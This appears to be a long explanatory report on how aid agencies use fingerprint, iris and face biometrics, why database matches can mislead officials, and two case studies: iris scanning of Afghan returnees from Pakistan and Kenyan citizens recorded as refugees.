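# Biometric identification in humanitarian aid and staff trust in database matches over testimony

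## How aid agencies identify people by fingerprint, iris and face

Aid agencies and host governments now identify millions of people by biometrics, meaning bodily features that a computer can measure and compare. In humanitarian work these are mostly fingerprints and irises, but the use of faces is growing. Officials use biometrics to decide whether a person is on the register, whether the person collecting food or cash is entitled to it, and whether someone has claimed before. Testimony is what people, or those who know them, say about these matters, and it may be the only other evidence when papers are missing. If a woman says she has never claimed aid before but the system matches her with someone already in the database, the official has to decide which to believe.

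People who need aid often lack identity papers. The World Bank estimates that a billion people have no proof of identity (cited in The Engine Room, *Biometrics in the Humanitarian Sector*, 2023), and people who flee a war or a flood lose documents or leave them behind. Asking the community also has limits. EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) argue in *Janus*, a design for aid registration developed with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that local committees and community leaders can judge who is eligible but are poor at remembering, over a long period, who has already registered.

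Biometrics can also protect recipients from intermediaries who take advantage of them. One of The Engine Room's interviewees described a community that drew its cash assistance with cards and PIN codes. Local shop operators kept a list of names and codes, and charged extra when a customer forgot their code. With fingerprints, recipients would have had no code to forget, so the operators could not have charged this fee.

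In Kenya, food distributors checked ration cards and fingerprints against the refugee register. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the World Food Programme (WFP) estimated that this saved $1.5 million a month, compared with $5.1 million spent on developing, testing and introducing the technology, according to the Pulitzer Center. But it is impossible to tell from a shorter list of claimants alone how many of those who dropped off it were duplicates.

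### From a finger to a match

Staff first enrol a person by capturing their fingerprint, iris or face and storing it, with or without a personal record attached. Software reduces the image to a template, a compact set of numbers. A fingerprint template can hold the points where ridges end or meet. For an iris, a widely used method produces a code of 2,048 ones and zeros.

The template contains no name, birthplace or nationality. Staff enter those details in the personal record, often from what the person says that day. If the person's account later conflicts with the database, it may therefore conflict with what a staff member wrote down earlier.

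Two captures of the same finger or eye are never identical, because the finger lands at a different angle or an eyelid droops. The software therefore scores how similar the two templates are and reports a match when the score passes a set threshold. Agencies use this comparison for verification and for one-to-many searches. Verification compares a person's biometric with the single stored entry they claim as their own, such as the entry behind a ration card. A one-to-many search compares it with every entry in the database to see whether the person is already there. Agencies use one-to-many searches for deduplication, which means finding people entered in a register more than once. When a search at registration returns a match, staff see a flag that the person seems to be registered already.

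Either use can produce two types of error. A false match occurs when the system treats samples from two different people as coming from one person. A false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise someone who has enrolled. Moving the match threshold to reduce one type of error increases the other, according to *IREX 10*, the iris-recognition test of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

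Who is harmed by a matching error depends on the task. At registration, a false match can deny aid to a newcomer who is entitled to it, while a false non-match lets someone register twice. EdalatNejad and colleagues hold that humanitarian principles oblige agencies to keep false matches rare at registration, even if more people register twice as a result. At a distribution point, a false non-match denies the rightful recipient their ration, while a false match gives it to someone else. A strict matching threshold therefore protects newcomers at registration, but the same threshold would leave some people without food at distribution.

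Iris recognition offers an unusually favourable trade-off between false matches and false non-matches. Daugman (2023), in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, expresses the threshold as the share of bits that may differ between two iris codes before the system rejects a match. In NIST trials of up to 1.2 trillion comparisons, a limit of 33% gave one false match in 3.4 million comparisons of different eyes. At 30% it was one in 2 billion, and at 28% one in 40 billion. Daugman reports that an operator can cut false matches by a factor of 10,000 or more while less than doubling false non-matches. He invented the method and so has reason to favour it, but NIST made the measurements.

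Misses in NIST's *IREX 10* identification track tend to come from people who blinked, moved or looked away during capture, and discarding the worst 1% of searches reduces the miss rate by almost 20%. Scanning both eyes helps only moderately, since a blink usually spoils both images. Field conditions push agencies towards accepting imperfect captures. UNHCR's fingerprint devices keep capturing for 30 seconds while the minimum acceptable quality drops from a high level to the lowest the agency will tolerate, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances*, a trade-press report from July 2026. Rejecting imperfect captures would leave more people out of the system, but a poor print taken at enrolment stays in the database and can cause problems at every later check.

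### The main systems and their size

UNHCR keeps its personal records in proGres, a database it first developed in 2003. According to UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems*, staff use proGres for registration, identity documents, cash assistance and protection casework, and UNHCR can give host governments and other partners access to it.

UNHCR stores the biometrics mainly in a companion system, the Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS), which it began introducing in 2015. Haberkorn writes on UNHCR's blog that BIMS records ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph from everyone aged five or older, and that the photograph is mainly for printing on documents. Because the database is central, staff at one site can find a person who enrolled at another, possibly years earlier and in a different country. UNHCR had started on a much smaller scale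 in 2002, scanning the irises of Afghans returning from Pakistan to prevent anyone from collecting a cash grant more than once.

In the Middle East, UNHCR also uses IrisGuard, a commercial system first introduced for Syrian refugees in Jordan. It collects two iris scans and a facial photograph, and refugees use it to pay in camp supermarkets and withdraw cash from bank machines. For food distributions elsewhere, the Global Distribution Tool checks collectors' identities against BIMS and records what each person picks up.

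Counts of the people in these systems vary slightly. Schimmel (2025), speaking for UNHCR at an identity-technology conference, said the agency's global identity system held 19 million people, almost 11 million of them with biometrics. Haberkorn's undated post gives almost 12 million biometric records, and Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric program facilitates cash aid delivery to 39k Afghan returnees*, from February 2024, gives at least 13 million. Some of the totals may include files that UNHCR has since closed, which would explain why the latest dated figure is the lowest. A reasonable estimate is 11 to 13 million. By July 2026 UNHCR was using BIMS, IrisGuard or both in more than 95 countries.

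The register is still growing, though more slowly. UNHCR supported the individual registration of 1.9 million people in 2025, down from 2.7 million the year before, according to its *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026). Funding shortfalls cut its registration capacity by almost half and left it less able to confirm that its existing data were accurate and up to date.

WFP's system, SCOPE, is a platform for managing recipients and what they receive, with biometrics as one option. WFP's *Internal Audit of SCOPE* (2021) counted almost 63.8 million identities in November 2020, of which WFP was actively managing 20.2 million, and found the platform in 68 of the 85 countries where WFP worked. Of the 3.2 million SCOPE cards that recipients had used by then, 58% relied on fingerprints and about a third on a PIN code. WFP assisted 120.9 million people in 2025, according to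 its *Annual Performance Report for 2025*, so even the 2020 count of identities equals more than half of that caseload.

WFP developed SCOPE mainly for cash and vouchers and has since extended it to in-kind food aid. In June 2023 it suspended relief and refugee assistance across Ethiopia after allegations that people were diverting food. It then commissioned a version of SCOPE that tracks commodities from warehouse to recipient and uses the platform's identity database for biometric verification. WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025) reports that two years later the rollout was complete in Ethiopia and under way in 17 other countries. WFP also endorsed the design of an organisation-wide deduplication system in 2025 and made progress on detecting duplicate registrations automatically, according to an annex to the same annual report. As a result, more WFP recipients are likely to undergo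 automated identity checks.

### Four ways a database answer can mislead

No biometric system can guarantee what UNHCR says of BIMS, that registered people "can no longer be lost or registered multiple times". A biometric system's result can mislead an official in four ways, and only two involve an error in comparing physical features.

In a false match, the system links a person to a stranger's record because their irises or fingerprints are similar enough to pass the matching threshold. A woman who has never enrolled may then truthfully deny having done so, but she has little evidence to offer because people don't carry proof that they never registered somewhere.

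A correct match can also lead to a wrong record. In these cases the fingerprint belongs to the person, but the name, nationality or status stored with it is false because a clerk made a mistake, files were mixed up, or the person gave false information years ago for their own reasons. For example, some Kenyan citizens have been recorded as refugees, a situation known as double registration. Scientists have had the same problem. Daugman recounts that some apparent false matches in early iris databases were in fact correct, because paid student volunteers had changed their names and enrolled several times.

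The number of aid records that are wrong in this way is unknown, but there are reasons to expect a fair number. WFP's auditors found that poor preparation by country offices had led to major data-quality problems, which the organisation was still struggling to resolve in 2021. UNHCR also has less capacity to check its records than it once did.

An official can draw the wrong conclusion even when both the match and the record are correct. An enrolment record shows that someone captured a person's biometric on a certain date, but not that the person received anything. Distribution logs can be misread in a similar way, because UNHCR's Global Distribution Tool lets a household name someone else to collect on its behalf. A man whose fingerprint appears beside last month's ration may have collected it for a neighbour, though this example is inferred from the tool's design and is not a documented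 case.

A false non-match occurs when a person is registered and says so, but the system fails to find or confirm their record. At a shop or cash machine, this immediately stops them from collecting aid unless there is a fallback, meaning another way to prove identity or collect aid when the biometric check fails or someone disputes it.

Laboratory accuracy tests measure false matches and false non-matches, not whether the stored nationality is right or whether an enrolment led to a payment. Better scanners and stricter thresholds therefore do not correct a wrong record or a wrong inference, and a reputation for accuracy may make both harder to contest.

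### How often a flag is wrong

The frequency of false flags in a one-to-many search is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let f be the chance that one comparison between two different people produces a false match, and N the number of people in the database. A single comparison avoids a false match with probability 1−f. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them avoid it with probability (1−f)^N. The chance that a newcomer falsely matches at least one entry is therefore

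1 − (1−f)^N,

which is close to N×f when that product is small.

EdalatNejad and colleagues apply this formula to aid registration. With f at 1 in 10,000, near the low end of the range they give for a single biometric sample, a search of a 10,000-person register would wrongly flag 63% of newcomers. That makes the error rate useless for a search, though it is tolerable in verification, which involves only one comparison. They propose requiring several samples to match at once. Two irises, each with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, have a joint rate of 1 in 100 million if their errors are independent, which reduces the share of newcomers wrongly flagged to about 1 in 10,000. However, each extra sample required to match adds a chance of missing a real duplicate.

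A larger register increases the chance that a new person is falsely flagged. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual agency's system. If a register holds 1,000,000 people and f is 1 in 100 million, about 1% of new people will get a false flag. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are already in the register, and the search finds 98 of those 100. About 98 of the 9,900 new applicants will also be flagged, so about half of the 196 flags that staff see will be false. If f is 1 in 10 billion instead, staff will see about one false flag and 98 true ones.

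| People in register | f | Already registered, of 10,000 applicants | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 100 | 98 | 98 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 100 | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 100 | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 980 | 90 | 92% |

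How far an official should trust a flag therefore depends on the size of the database and how common repeat claims are, as well as on the threshold. In the lower rows of the table, where nearly everyone is honest, most flags can be false even though the system errs on only 1% of new people. The official sees the same screen in all five cases. Only a small engineering change separates the first two rows. In Daugman's figures, tightening the permitted disagreement between two iris codes from 31% to 29% reduces the false match rate for a single eye from about 1 in 165 million to a predicted 1 in 9 billion.

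Searching an entire register for duplicates is even harder, because every entry must be compared with every other. A register of N people contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion for a million people. At a false match rate of 1 in 100 million comparisons, those pairs would produce about 5,000 false matches. Daugman likens this to the birthday problem, in which a group of just 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. At a false match rate of 1 in a billion, a register of more than about 37,000 people is more likely than not to produce at least one false match.

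The risk of a false match also depends on the population, because iris patterns vary less in some groups than in others. Daugman calculates that, with one eye and the 28% limit, about 134,000 people from the least varied group could enrol before a false match became likely, compared with just over a million from the most varied. A West African sample fell near the low end, which is a concern because agencies use iris recognition widely in Africa. Using both eyes or a stricter limit would allow far more people to enrol before a false match became likely.

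Of the three, faces give the least information for telling people apart. Biometric Update reports that UNHCR may come to use them for deduplication. It also reports a vendor's internal test on visa photographs, in which the software missed only 0.28% of genuine pairs with the false match rate, f, set at 1 in a million. That would work well for verification, but by the formula above, the same setting would wrongly flag about 63% of newcomers to a register of a million people.

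The formula indicates scale but can't replace measurement, because it treats every comparison as an independent draw with the same odds. In practice, identical twins defeat current face recognition, and bad images cluster in particular places. *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (2023) explicitly warns against inferring a search system's rate of false flags from its rate per comparison. Studies reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) found that as a face database grows, the most similar wrong candidate looks more like the person being searched for. This affects adjudication, in which a person reviews a match or failed match before the agency acts on it. When a search of a million faces returns the wrong person, the reviewer is comparing photographs of two people who look very similar, and may well conclude that they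 are the same person.

Direct tests show how accurate one-to-many search can be. NIST's iris test ranks software by how many enrolled people it misses when 1 in 100 searches produces a false flag, the same rate as in the first row of the table. In NIST's fingerprint test of 2025, the vendor Idemia Public Security missed 3 in 10,000 at a false-flag rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower, searching 1.6 million images, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. At 1 in 1,000, the 9,900 new applicants in the illustration would receive about ten false flags, and roughly nine in ten of all flags would be true. A flag would then be strong evidence that an official should not ignore, but about ten truthful applicants would face an official with good reason to doubt them. UNHCR's description of BIMS gives no false-flag rate, so outsiders cannot work out how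 many truthful people it wrongly flags.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. An official who weighs a flag against the applicant's account and then accepts it is not showing this bias, even if the flag later proves false. The distinction is hard to draw in a busy office, which is one reason researchers have turned to experiments on how automated output changes human judgement. A system's design also determines what information officials can weigh. To protect recipients' privacy, EdalatNejad and colleagues built Janus to return a single bit, present or absent. The official gets no name, photograph or date to compare with the applicant's account, and the designers leave it to the agency's "other processes" to ensure that staff use the answer correctly.

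## Iris scans of Afghans returning from Pakistan

UNHCR's first biometric system scanned the irises of Afghans returning from Pakistan. The agency refused the return grant to anyone whose iris was already in its database. Staff had little information for judging a match because the database held no names. They could see that an iris matched but not whose it was.

### One grant per person

UNHCR and the Afghan government began helping refugees return home in March 2002, after the fall of the Taliban. Each returnee could collect one aid package. UNHCR's *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology* (2002) lists its contents as $5 to $30 for transport, a kit with a plastic tarpaulin, soap and hygiene items, and wheat flour from WFP. Some people, whom UNHCR called "recyclers", then crossed back into Pakistan and applied again. In AP's *U.N. Afghan Aid Program Relies on Iris Scanning*,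 UNHCR spokeswoman Maki Shinohara attributed this to desperation but said the agency had to account to donors for the money.

Before the scanners arrived, staff relied on interviews, family photographs and their own memory for faces. By October 2002 they had turned away more than 396,000 people as false claimants and helped 1.5 million return home. UNHCR's *Iris testing of returning Afghans passes 200,000 mark* (2003) reports that staff refused more than 73,000 families in 2002, including about 22,000 they found had already gone home and collected the package. Nobody measured how many of these refusals were mistaken. This screening surely made errors too, so a fair judgement of the iris system has to compare the two.

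The iris test began on 30 September 2002 at Takhta Baig, near Peshawar, for everyone over 16. When UNHCR extended the test in 2003, the minimum age was 12. The agency lowered it to six in mid-July, after staff noticed that some children passing through looked familiar and suspected that adults were taking them across repeatedly to collect more aid.

The returnee looked into an eyepiece, apparently with only one eye, while an operator took an infrared image. Software turned the image into a code and ran a one-to-many search against the codes from all the centres. If it found no match, it stored the code and issued a number, and UNHCR cleared the person to collect the package on arrival in Afghanistan. If it found a match, it raised an alarm and displayed the number from the earlier enrolment, according to IT World Canada. UNHCR refused the package. The number was little help in a dispute because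 UNHCR recorded no name, age or destination with the code. The local servers exchanged data only every 24 to 48 hours, so the search could miss someone who visited two centres in quick succession.

In the trial, the scan came before the other checks. By May 2003 mobile teams were completing the paperwork in advance, and the scan had become the last step at the Peshawar centre, according to IRIN's *PAKISTAN* (2003). If the scan flagged someone there, it did so after staff would normally have questioned the family. At a border post that AFP visited that July, however, staff still verified families after the scan.

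The pilot enrolled about 15,000 people, and by October 2003 UNHCR had checked 202,000. An undated University of Cambridge page puts the number at about 800,000, and by August 2021 the database held more than four million images. The grant also grew, and by August 2016, when UNHCR was still using the iris test, it was $400 a person, according to Dawn's *500 Afghan refugee families returning every day to Afghanistan* (2016). A wrongful refusal therefore cost a returnee far more in the later years, and the larger database also made wrongful refusals more likely.

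### A match that nobody could disprove

The main criticism of the design comes partly from inside UNHCR. Karl Steinacker, who was in charge of the agency's registration, biometrics and digital identity work for several years, co-wrote *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age* (Jacobsen and Steinacker, 2021), a post for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The post traces the problem to a measure UNHCR took to protect refugees. The agency stored iris scans anonymously so that nobody could use them except to detect repeat claims.

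Suppose the system mistakes a young woman for someone who passed through a year earlier. If the stored record included a name, age or photograph, an official might see that it belonged to a man of 60 and pay her. Because the iris scan is anonymous, neither she nor the official can establish that it is someone else's. Jacobsen and Steinacker add that no UNHCR employee could overturn the result, so that "by default, the machine is always 'right'". This goes further than automation bias, because even an official who doubts the match has no authority to overrule it.

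Few returnees had papers to support their account. Scalettaris writes in *Surveillance as Protection*, a chapter on UNHCR's work with Afghans, that most people had no identity document and that nobody had registered their births. Even a passport would not have proved their account, because the iris scans were stored without any details to compare it with. The circumstances of a claim might have been more helpful. For example, if four members of a family were new to the database and only the fifth matched, a repeat claim would have been less plausible, at least for an adult. An official could have considered that if the rules had allowed it.

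In the first days, staff seem to have checked more than the scanner match. On the opening day, the scanner flagged two people who had applied twice, and UNHCR sent them away after "further checks" showed that they had received assistance earlier that year. UNHCR did not describe these checks. Jacobsen and Steinacker's account may therefore fit the established programme better than the trial.

Neither Jacobsen and Steinacker nor UNHCR's reports and the press coverage from 2002 and 2003 identify a returnee who lost the grant because of a false match. Jacobsen and Steinacker argue that false matches were statistically likely and that nobody could have proved one. The lack of a known victim is only weak evidence that there were none, because false and true matches alike would have left only a refusal and an anonymous code. It is still some evidence, since a family could have complained to a journalist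 or another agency.

Jacobsen and Steinacker date the discovery of the flaw to 15 years after the system's introduction, or about 2017, but Jacobsen had already published the objection in 2015. Her article, summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Rethinking the Use of Biometric Systems for Refugee Management*, argued that without a link to personal data, officials could neither correct a false match nor confirm that an applicant was lying. Anonymity also protected people less than UNHCR supposed. In 2003, Statewatch's *Afghanistan* pointed out that iris scans are personal data even without a name, and that anyone holding a second set of scans with names attached could identify the people in UNHCR's set.

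Jacobsen argues more broadly that the programme was an experiment on refugees, a claim she first made in *Making design safe for citizens* in 2010. In *Political Violence and Humanitarian Technology*, she notes that returnees had to undergo the scan to get aid, and that nobody had used the equipment in such heat and dust before. A technical failure could therefore become a humanitarian one. She quotes UNHCR's phrase "experimental iris testing", although in the agency's October 2003 story it refers to a single trial centre in the Afghan city of Khost. Still, UNHCR expanded the programme without any way to find out how often it wrongly refused people, which a properly run experiment would have measured.

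### UNHCR's confidence and the woman called Amena

UNHCR staff expressed few doubts at the time. In the first week of the trial, Rifaat Tajik, who worked at Takhta Baig, said, "How can they argue now, the machine can't make a mistake." Tajik said staff previously had to recognise people by sight, and refugees had accused them of unfairness. A UNHCR spokesman called the test almost foolproof in VOA's *UN Uses Technology to Prevent Refugee Fraud in Afghanistan* (2003). That October, UNHCR reported that the technology had "performed flawlessly".

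UNHCR cannot have based that last claim on a measured rate of false matches, because its design gave it no way to tell a false match from a true one. In context, the agency was describing equipment that kept working in the heat and dust. In *Reflections on sensing practice and power*, Alexander (2017) finds that the aid workers seemed relieved, because a device that appeared infallible reduced their responsibility for refusing desperate people. Tajik's words fit this reading, but Tajik is only one employee, quoted in a story that UNHCR wrote to publicise the trial.

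These accounts describe only one refusal in detail, that of a woman who confirmed the scanner's result. Johns (2017) opens *Data, Detection, and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law* with her case. She sits in front of the camera, an alarm sounds, and officials refuse her the grant. When asked, she admits that she has applied several times under pressure from her family.

Johns introduces her with the words "let us call her Amena" and cites UNHCR's story of 3 October 2002 about an unnamed woman who admitted to eight claims. UNHCR wrote that her husband kept making her return with their five children, and that she hoped the scanner would persuade him to stop. Shinohara told AP about what seems to be the same woman. Amena is therefore almost certainly an invented name for a real person, whom only UNHCR describes. Johns also appears to have merged two cases. Her Amena loses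 the grant because she received assistance earlier the same year, but UNHCR reported that detail about the two people it caught on the opening day.

UNHCR seems to have refused the woman on the second day of the trial, when the database was a day old. The match could show only that staff had scanned her since Monday. She herself said that she had made eight claims and received money. With so few irises stored, a false match would have been very rare, so the flags on the 12 other people that day were probably right too. But these early matches are a poor guide to how the system performed once it held millions of irises.

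### What the number of refusals can show

UNHCR's press briefing *Afghanistan* (August 2003) reported that the system had identified some 600 repeat claimants among the 250,000 people who had returned from Pakistan that year. Even if all of these matches were wrong, there were no more than about 600 false matches, which sets an upper limit on the false match rate. Dividing by all 250,000 returnees would make the system look more accurate than the evidence allows, because UNHCR had not scanned most of the children. UNHCR's *Afghan children face iris test with wide-eyed wonder* (2003) gives the number checked between January and July as just over 120,000.

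The database began the year with about 15,000 people from the pilot and grew to about 135,000. Each new person was therefore up against the original 15,000 and, on average, half of the 120,000 who enrolled that year. The number of comparisons was about

120,000 × (15,000 + 60,000) = 9 billion.

If all 600 flags had been false, the false match rate would have been 600 in 9 billion, or about 7 in 100 million, and it cannot have been much higher. Under the formula for one-to-many searches, that rate would produce 23 false flags for every 100 first-time returnees at four million images. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that nobody tried to claim twice.

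Later figures reduce this upper limit. By 10 October 2003, UNHCR had checked 202,000 people and flagged about 1,000, including some 200 in the pilot. Subtracting the earlier totals leaves about 67,000 checks and 200 flags for roughly the last two months.

| Period | People checked | Average number of irises stored | Flags | Flags per 100 checks | Highest possible false match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
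| Pilot, late 2002 | 15,000 | 7,500 | 200 | 1.3 | 180 in 100 million |
| January to July 2003 | 120,000 | 75,000 | 600 | 0.5 | 7 in 100 million |
| August to early October 2003 | 67,000 | 168,500 | 200 | 0.3 | 2 in 100 million |

These figures also suggest that most of the flags were correct. Between the pilot and the autumn of 2003, the share of people flagged fell by more than three-quarters, even though the average number of stored irises rose about 22-fold. If false matches had caused most of the flags, that share should have risen steeply. At the autumn ceiling of 2 false matches in 100 million, false matches could explain at most about 160 of the 600 flags from January to July and only two of the 200 from the pilot. At least 600 of the first 1,000 flags were probably correct, provided that the false match rate stayed roughly constant and that UNHCR's rounded totals are close to the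 truth. But with four million stored images, even a rate at the autumn ceiling would produce about seven false flags per 100 searches.

The fall in the share flagged is also consistent with UNHCR's view that the scanner deterred repeat claims. Its spokesman Jack Redden told IRIN in May 2003 that the scan had almost eliminated the problem. But the number of flags was also low because almost all of the 1.5 million people who went home from Pakistan in 2002 did so before the scans began, so anyone who had collected a grant that year could collect another in 2003 without producing a match. Refusing 600 people at $30 each directly saved at most $18,000 in cash, plus the kits and food. UNHCR had budgeted about $2 a scan for the trial, which would come to $240,000 for 120,000 people. Whether the programme saved money overall depends on how many people it deterred, which nobody counted.

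The iris trials that Daugman reports give a better estimate of the number of errors. UNHCR's accounts do not include the matching threshold, but his figures can be used to estimate how many false flags different thresholds would have produced. A threshold allowing up to 33% disagreement between iris codes gives one false match in 3.4 million comparisons, which would have meant about 6,000 false flags by October 2003. UNHCR's system produced about 1,000 flags of any kind, so its threshold was almost certainly stricter. The table below assumes one iris per person and a constant threshold.

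| Permitted disagreement | False match rate per comparison | Expected false flags by October 2003 | Expected false flags by four million images | Chance of a false flag at four million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 1 in 165 million | 120 | 48,000 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 1 in 2 billion | 10 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 28% | 1 in 40 billion | Fewer than 1 | 200 | 0.01% |

These numbers support Jacobsen and Steinacker's claim that false matches were likely over the life of the programme. Even the strictest setting in the table would have led UNHCR to wrongly refuse about 200 people. But these figures are projections from test rates, and images from a border post may have given worse results than those in the trials. UNHCR could also have tightened the threshold as the database grew, which would have limited the number of false matches.

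According to Chicago Policy Review, Jacobsen's 2015 article used a much higher expected error rate, 3%, and calculated 60,000 false matches in a refugee population of two million. If the system had wrongly flagged 3% of first-time returnees, the 202,000 checks up to October 2003 would have produced about 6,000 flags, six times as many as UNHCR reported. The calculation also applies one fixed rate to everyone, although each person's risk of a false match rises with the size of the database. The 60,000 figure is therefore not a sound estimate of how many Afghans UNHCR wrongly refused.

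### Later systems and the old database

According to Jacobsen and Steinacker, UNHCR never used the anonymous design anywhere else. Its current system, BIMS, links each image to a named person. It stores both irises, ten fingerprints and a photograph, so staff have several ways to check and resolve a disputed match, although the stored personal details may be wrong.

Recording names creates a danger that the Afghan database was meant to avoid. Jacobsen and Steinacker wrote in August 2021, as the Taliban retook Afghanistan and were reported to have captured US military biometric devices. Those devices held identifiable data, including records of Afghans who had worked with coalition forces. Jacobsen and Steinacker conclude that neither anonymous nor named records offer an easy solution.

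At that point UNHCR still held the four million images. Jacobsen and Steinacker argued that if Afghans fled to Pakistan again, many would be people who had already returned once with UNHCR's help. The database would match them correctly but serve no purpose, because they would need aid for a new reason. Jacobsen and Steinacker urged UNHCR to prepare to destroy the database, and noted that the people in it had never consented to UNHCR keeping it beyond its useful life.

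UNHCR has since consulted some of its critics. Jacobsen was one of ten experts it asked for advice on its registration and biometrics policy, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Senior Researcher* (2023). In September 2025, UNHCR was still using biometric checks as part of its cash assistance to people returning from Pakistan. It assisted some 126,500 returnees that month.

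## Kenyan citizens recorded as refugees

In Kenya, UNHCR stored names and nationalities with its fingerprints, so an official who got a match could see whose record it was, which staff at the Afghan return centres could not. But tens of thousands of Kenyan citizens are recorded in the refugee database as Somalis, a problem known as double registration. Many are there because they or a relative once told UNHCR that they had fled Somalia. When they later applied for a Kenyan identity card, the government found their fingerprints among those of refugees and refused to issue one.

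Nobody has counted the people affected, but the usual estimate is about 40,000. It appears in *Biometric purgatory* (Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative, 2021), which summarises research by Haki na Sheria, a human rights organisation in Garissa, Kenya.

### Why citizens registered as refugees

About 2.8 million Kenyans are ethnic Somalis, and most live in Garissa, Wajir and Mandera, counties on the border with Somalia. These counties are among the least developed in the country, according to *Statsborgerskap og nasjonalt ID-kort for kenyansk-somaliere (før innføringen av Maisha-kort)* (2025), a report by Landinfo, the Norwegian immigration authorities' country-information centre. Landinfo's Kenyan Somali sources all said that the government had long treated the area more as a security problem than as a place to invest in.

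The Dadaab refugee camps opened in Garissa in 1991, when civil war drove Somalis across the border. They were meant for about 90,000 people and held an estimated 460,000 by 2011, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication. Northern Kenya suffered a severe drought from 1992 and several more in the following decades. Refugees in the camps received food, medical care and schooling that the herders around them often could not get. According to Lepapa's *Project Profile* (2026), part of an investigation for The Elephant, a UNHCR project report found that people living near the camps were in many ways poorer and more desperate than the refugees.

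Adults often made the decision to register on children's behalf. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 16 Kenyan Somalis whom the government had refused identity cards, all found through Haki na Sheria. Each said that a parent, adult relative or family friend had taken them to a camp between 1992 and 2016 and registered them because the family lacked food, water or shelter. Two were under three at the time. Four stayed only a few hours or days, long enough to collect food. One man was eight when his family went to the camp after all 50 of their cows died.

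Larger families received larger rations, so some adults also registered the children of relatives or neighbours, occasionally without the parents' consent. Other people registered because they hoped to be resettled abroad. Adan Gure told Okata for *Stateless at Home*, an April 2026 Inter Press Service report, that he moved into the camp in 2005 to join his wife and children, who had registered five years earlier. They went to Canada in 2007, and he is still in Kenya.

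Some people became double-registered without anyone lying. According to *Navigating the legal landscape of double registration in Kenya* (Gitahi, 2024), Kenyan law makes a child a citizen if either parent is one, but UNHCR's database also includes children of Kenyan women who married refugees and lived in the camps. A record that described such a child as the child of a Somali refugee could be accurate but omit the mother's Kenyan citizenship.

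### How UNHCR's records reached the government

UNHCR began registering refugees in Kenya in the early 1990s, at the government's request, and began taking fingerprints there in about 2007, hoping to stop people from collecting rations twice. It soon learned that Kenyan citizens were also in the camps. In a 2008 report quoted by Lepapa, UNHCR wrote that one of its projects had helped identify more than 10,000 Kenyans in Dadaab, and that they would all be off the register within months.

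UNHCR had been planning since 2005 to transfer refugee data to the government, and talks on joint registration started in 2012. In April 2014, after a series of attacks by the Somali armed group al-Shabaab, Kenyan police rounded up Somalis in Nairobi, both refugees and citizens. Law enforcement agencies asked for data from proGres during the operation, but UNHCR refused because sharing it would have breached its data principles. In April 2016, UNHCR gave the government's refugee department access to proGres as part of handing over responsibility for registration. UNHCR told Lepapa that the agreement limited access to trained officials and barred uses unrelated to protection. Neither party has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it allowed registrars to use refugee records to decide who was a citizen.

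UNHCR wanted joint registration partly to stay involved and protect refugees, and it considered the government's own database inferior. An anonymous government source told Lepapa that the government wanted access because it feared that refugees were obtaining Kenyan identity cards. This fear had some basis, since several of Landinfo's sources said that some Somalis get a card by posing as the child of a Kenyan, and that some refugees avoid registering their children so that they can try this at 18. Searching refugee records before issuing proof of citizenship therefore has a legitimate purpose.

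The problem seems to predate the 2016 handover, when most accounts say it began. *Biometric purgatory* says that UNHCR shared the database from 2012. That same year, Abdikadir Salat Gedi took the registrar of persons and the refugee commissioner to court in what a judge later called a similar situation. Registrars may already have had many of the fingerprints. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it sent everyone it registered to the National Registration Bureau, which issues identity cards to citizens and refugees, and that the bureau took its own fingerprints. Privacy International's *When ID leaves you without identity* says that UNHCR also helped the government build an ink-based refugee database that worked with the bureau's fingerprint system.

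If these accounts are right, the government could have refused some applicants without opening proGres, and UNHCR's decision in 2016 widened an existing practice. However, 15 of the 16 people Human Rights Watch interviewed recalled only UNHCR staff registering them. Their memories are weak evidence on this point, since some were small children at the time and others may not have known who the officials worked for.

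UNHCR did little to find out how sharing the data would affect the Kenyans in it. It began using a new version of proGres in 2015 but had not carried out a data protection impact assessment by April 2020, according to a UN financial report that Lepapa cites. Keren Weitzberg, a researcher on biometrics in East Africa, told Lepapa that the agency shared the data without thinking through the consequences for citizens in the refugee system. UNHCR had itself counted at least 10,000 such people in 2008.

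### From fingerprints to refusal

Every Kenyan must apply for an identity card at 18. The applicant fills in a form that asks for tribe, clan and family, and must bring a parent's identity card and, usually, a birth certificate. Staff take a photograph, a signature and ten fingerprints. Unlike most Kenyans, ethnic Somalis and some other border populations have also had to appear before a vetting committee. Those who pass receive a temporary "waiting card" while the application goes to Nairobi.

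The bureau then runs a one-to-many search in its fingerprint system, which holds the prints of citizens, refugees and other foreigners. People interviewed by The Elephant said officials may also search proGres. The government did not answer the publication's questions about this, but registration bureau staff told Landinfo in 2023 that the identity card and refugee databases were linked, and that fingerprints could show whether an applicant had registered as a refugee.

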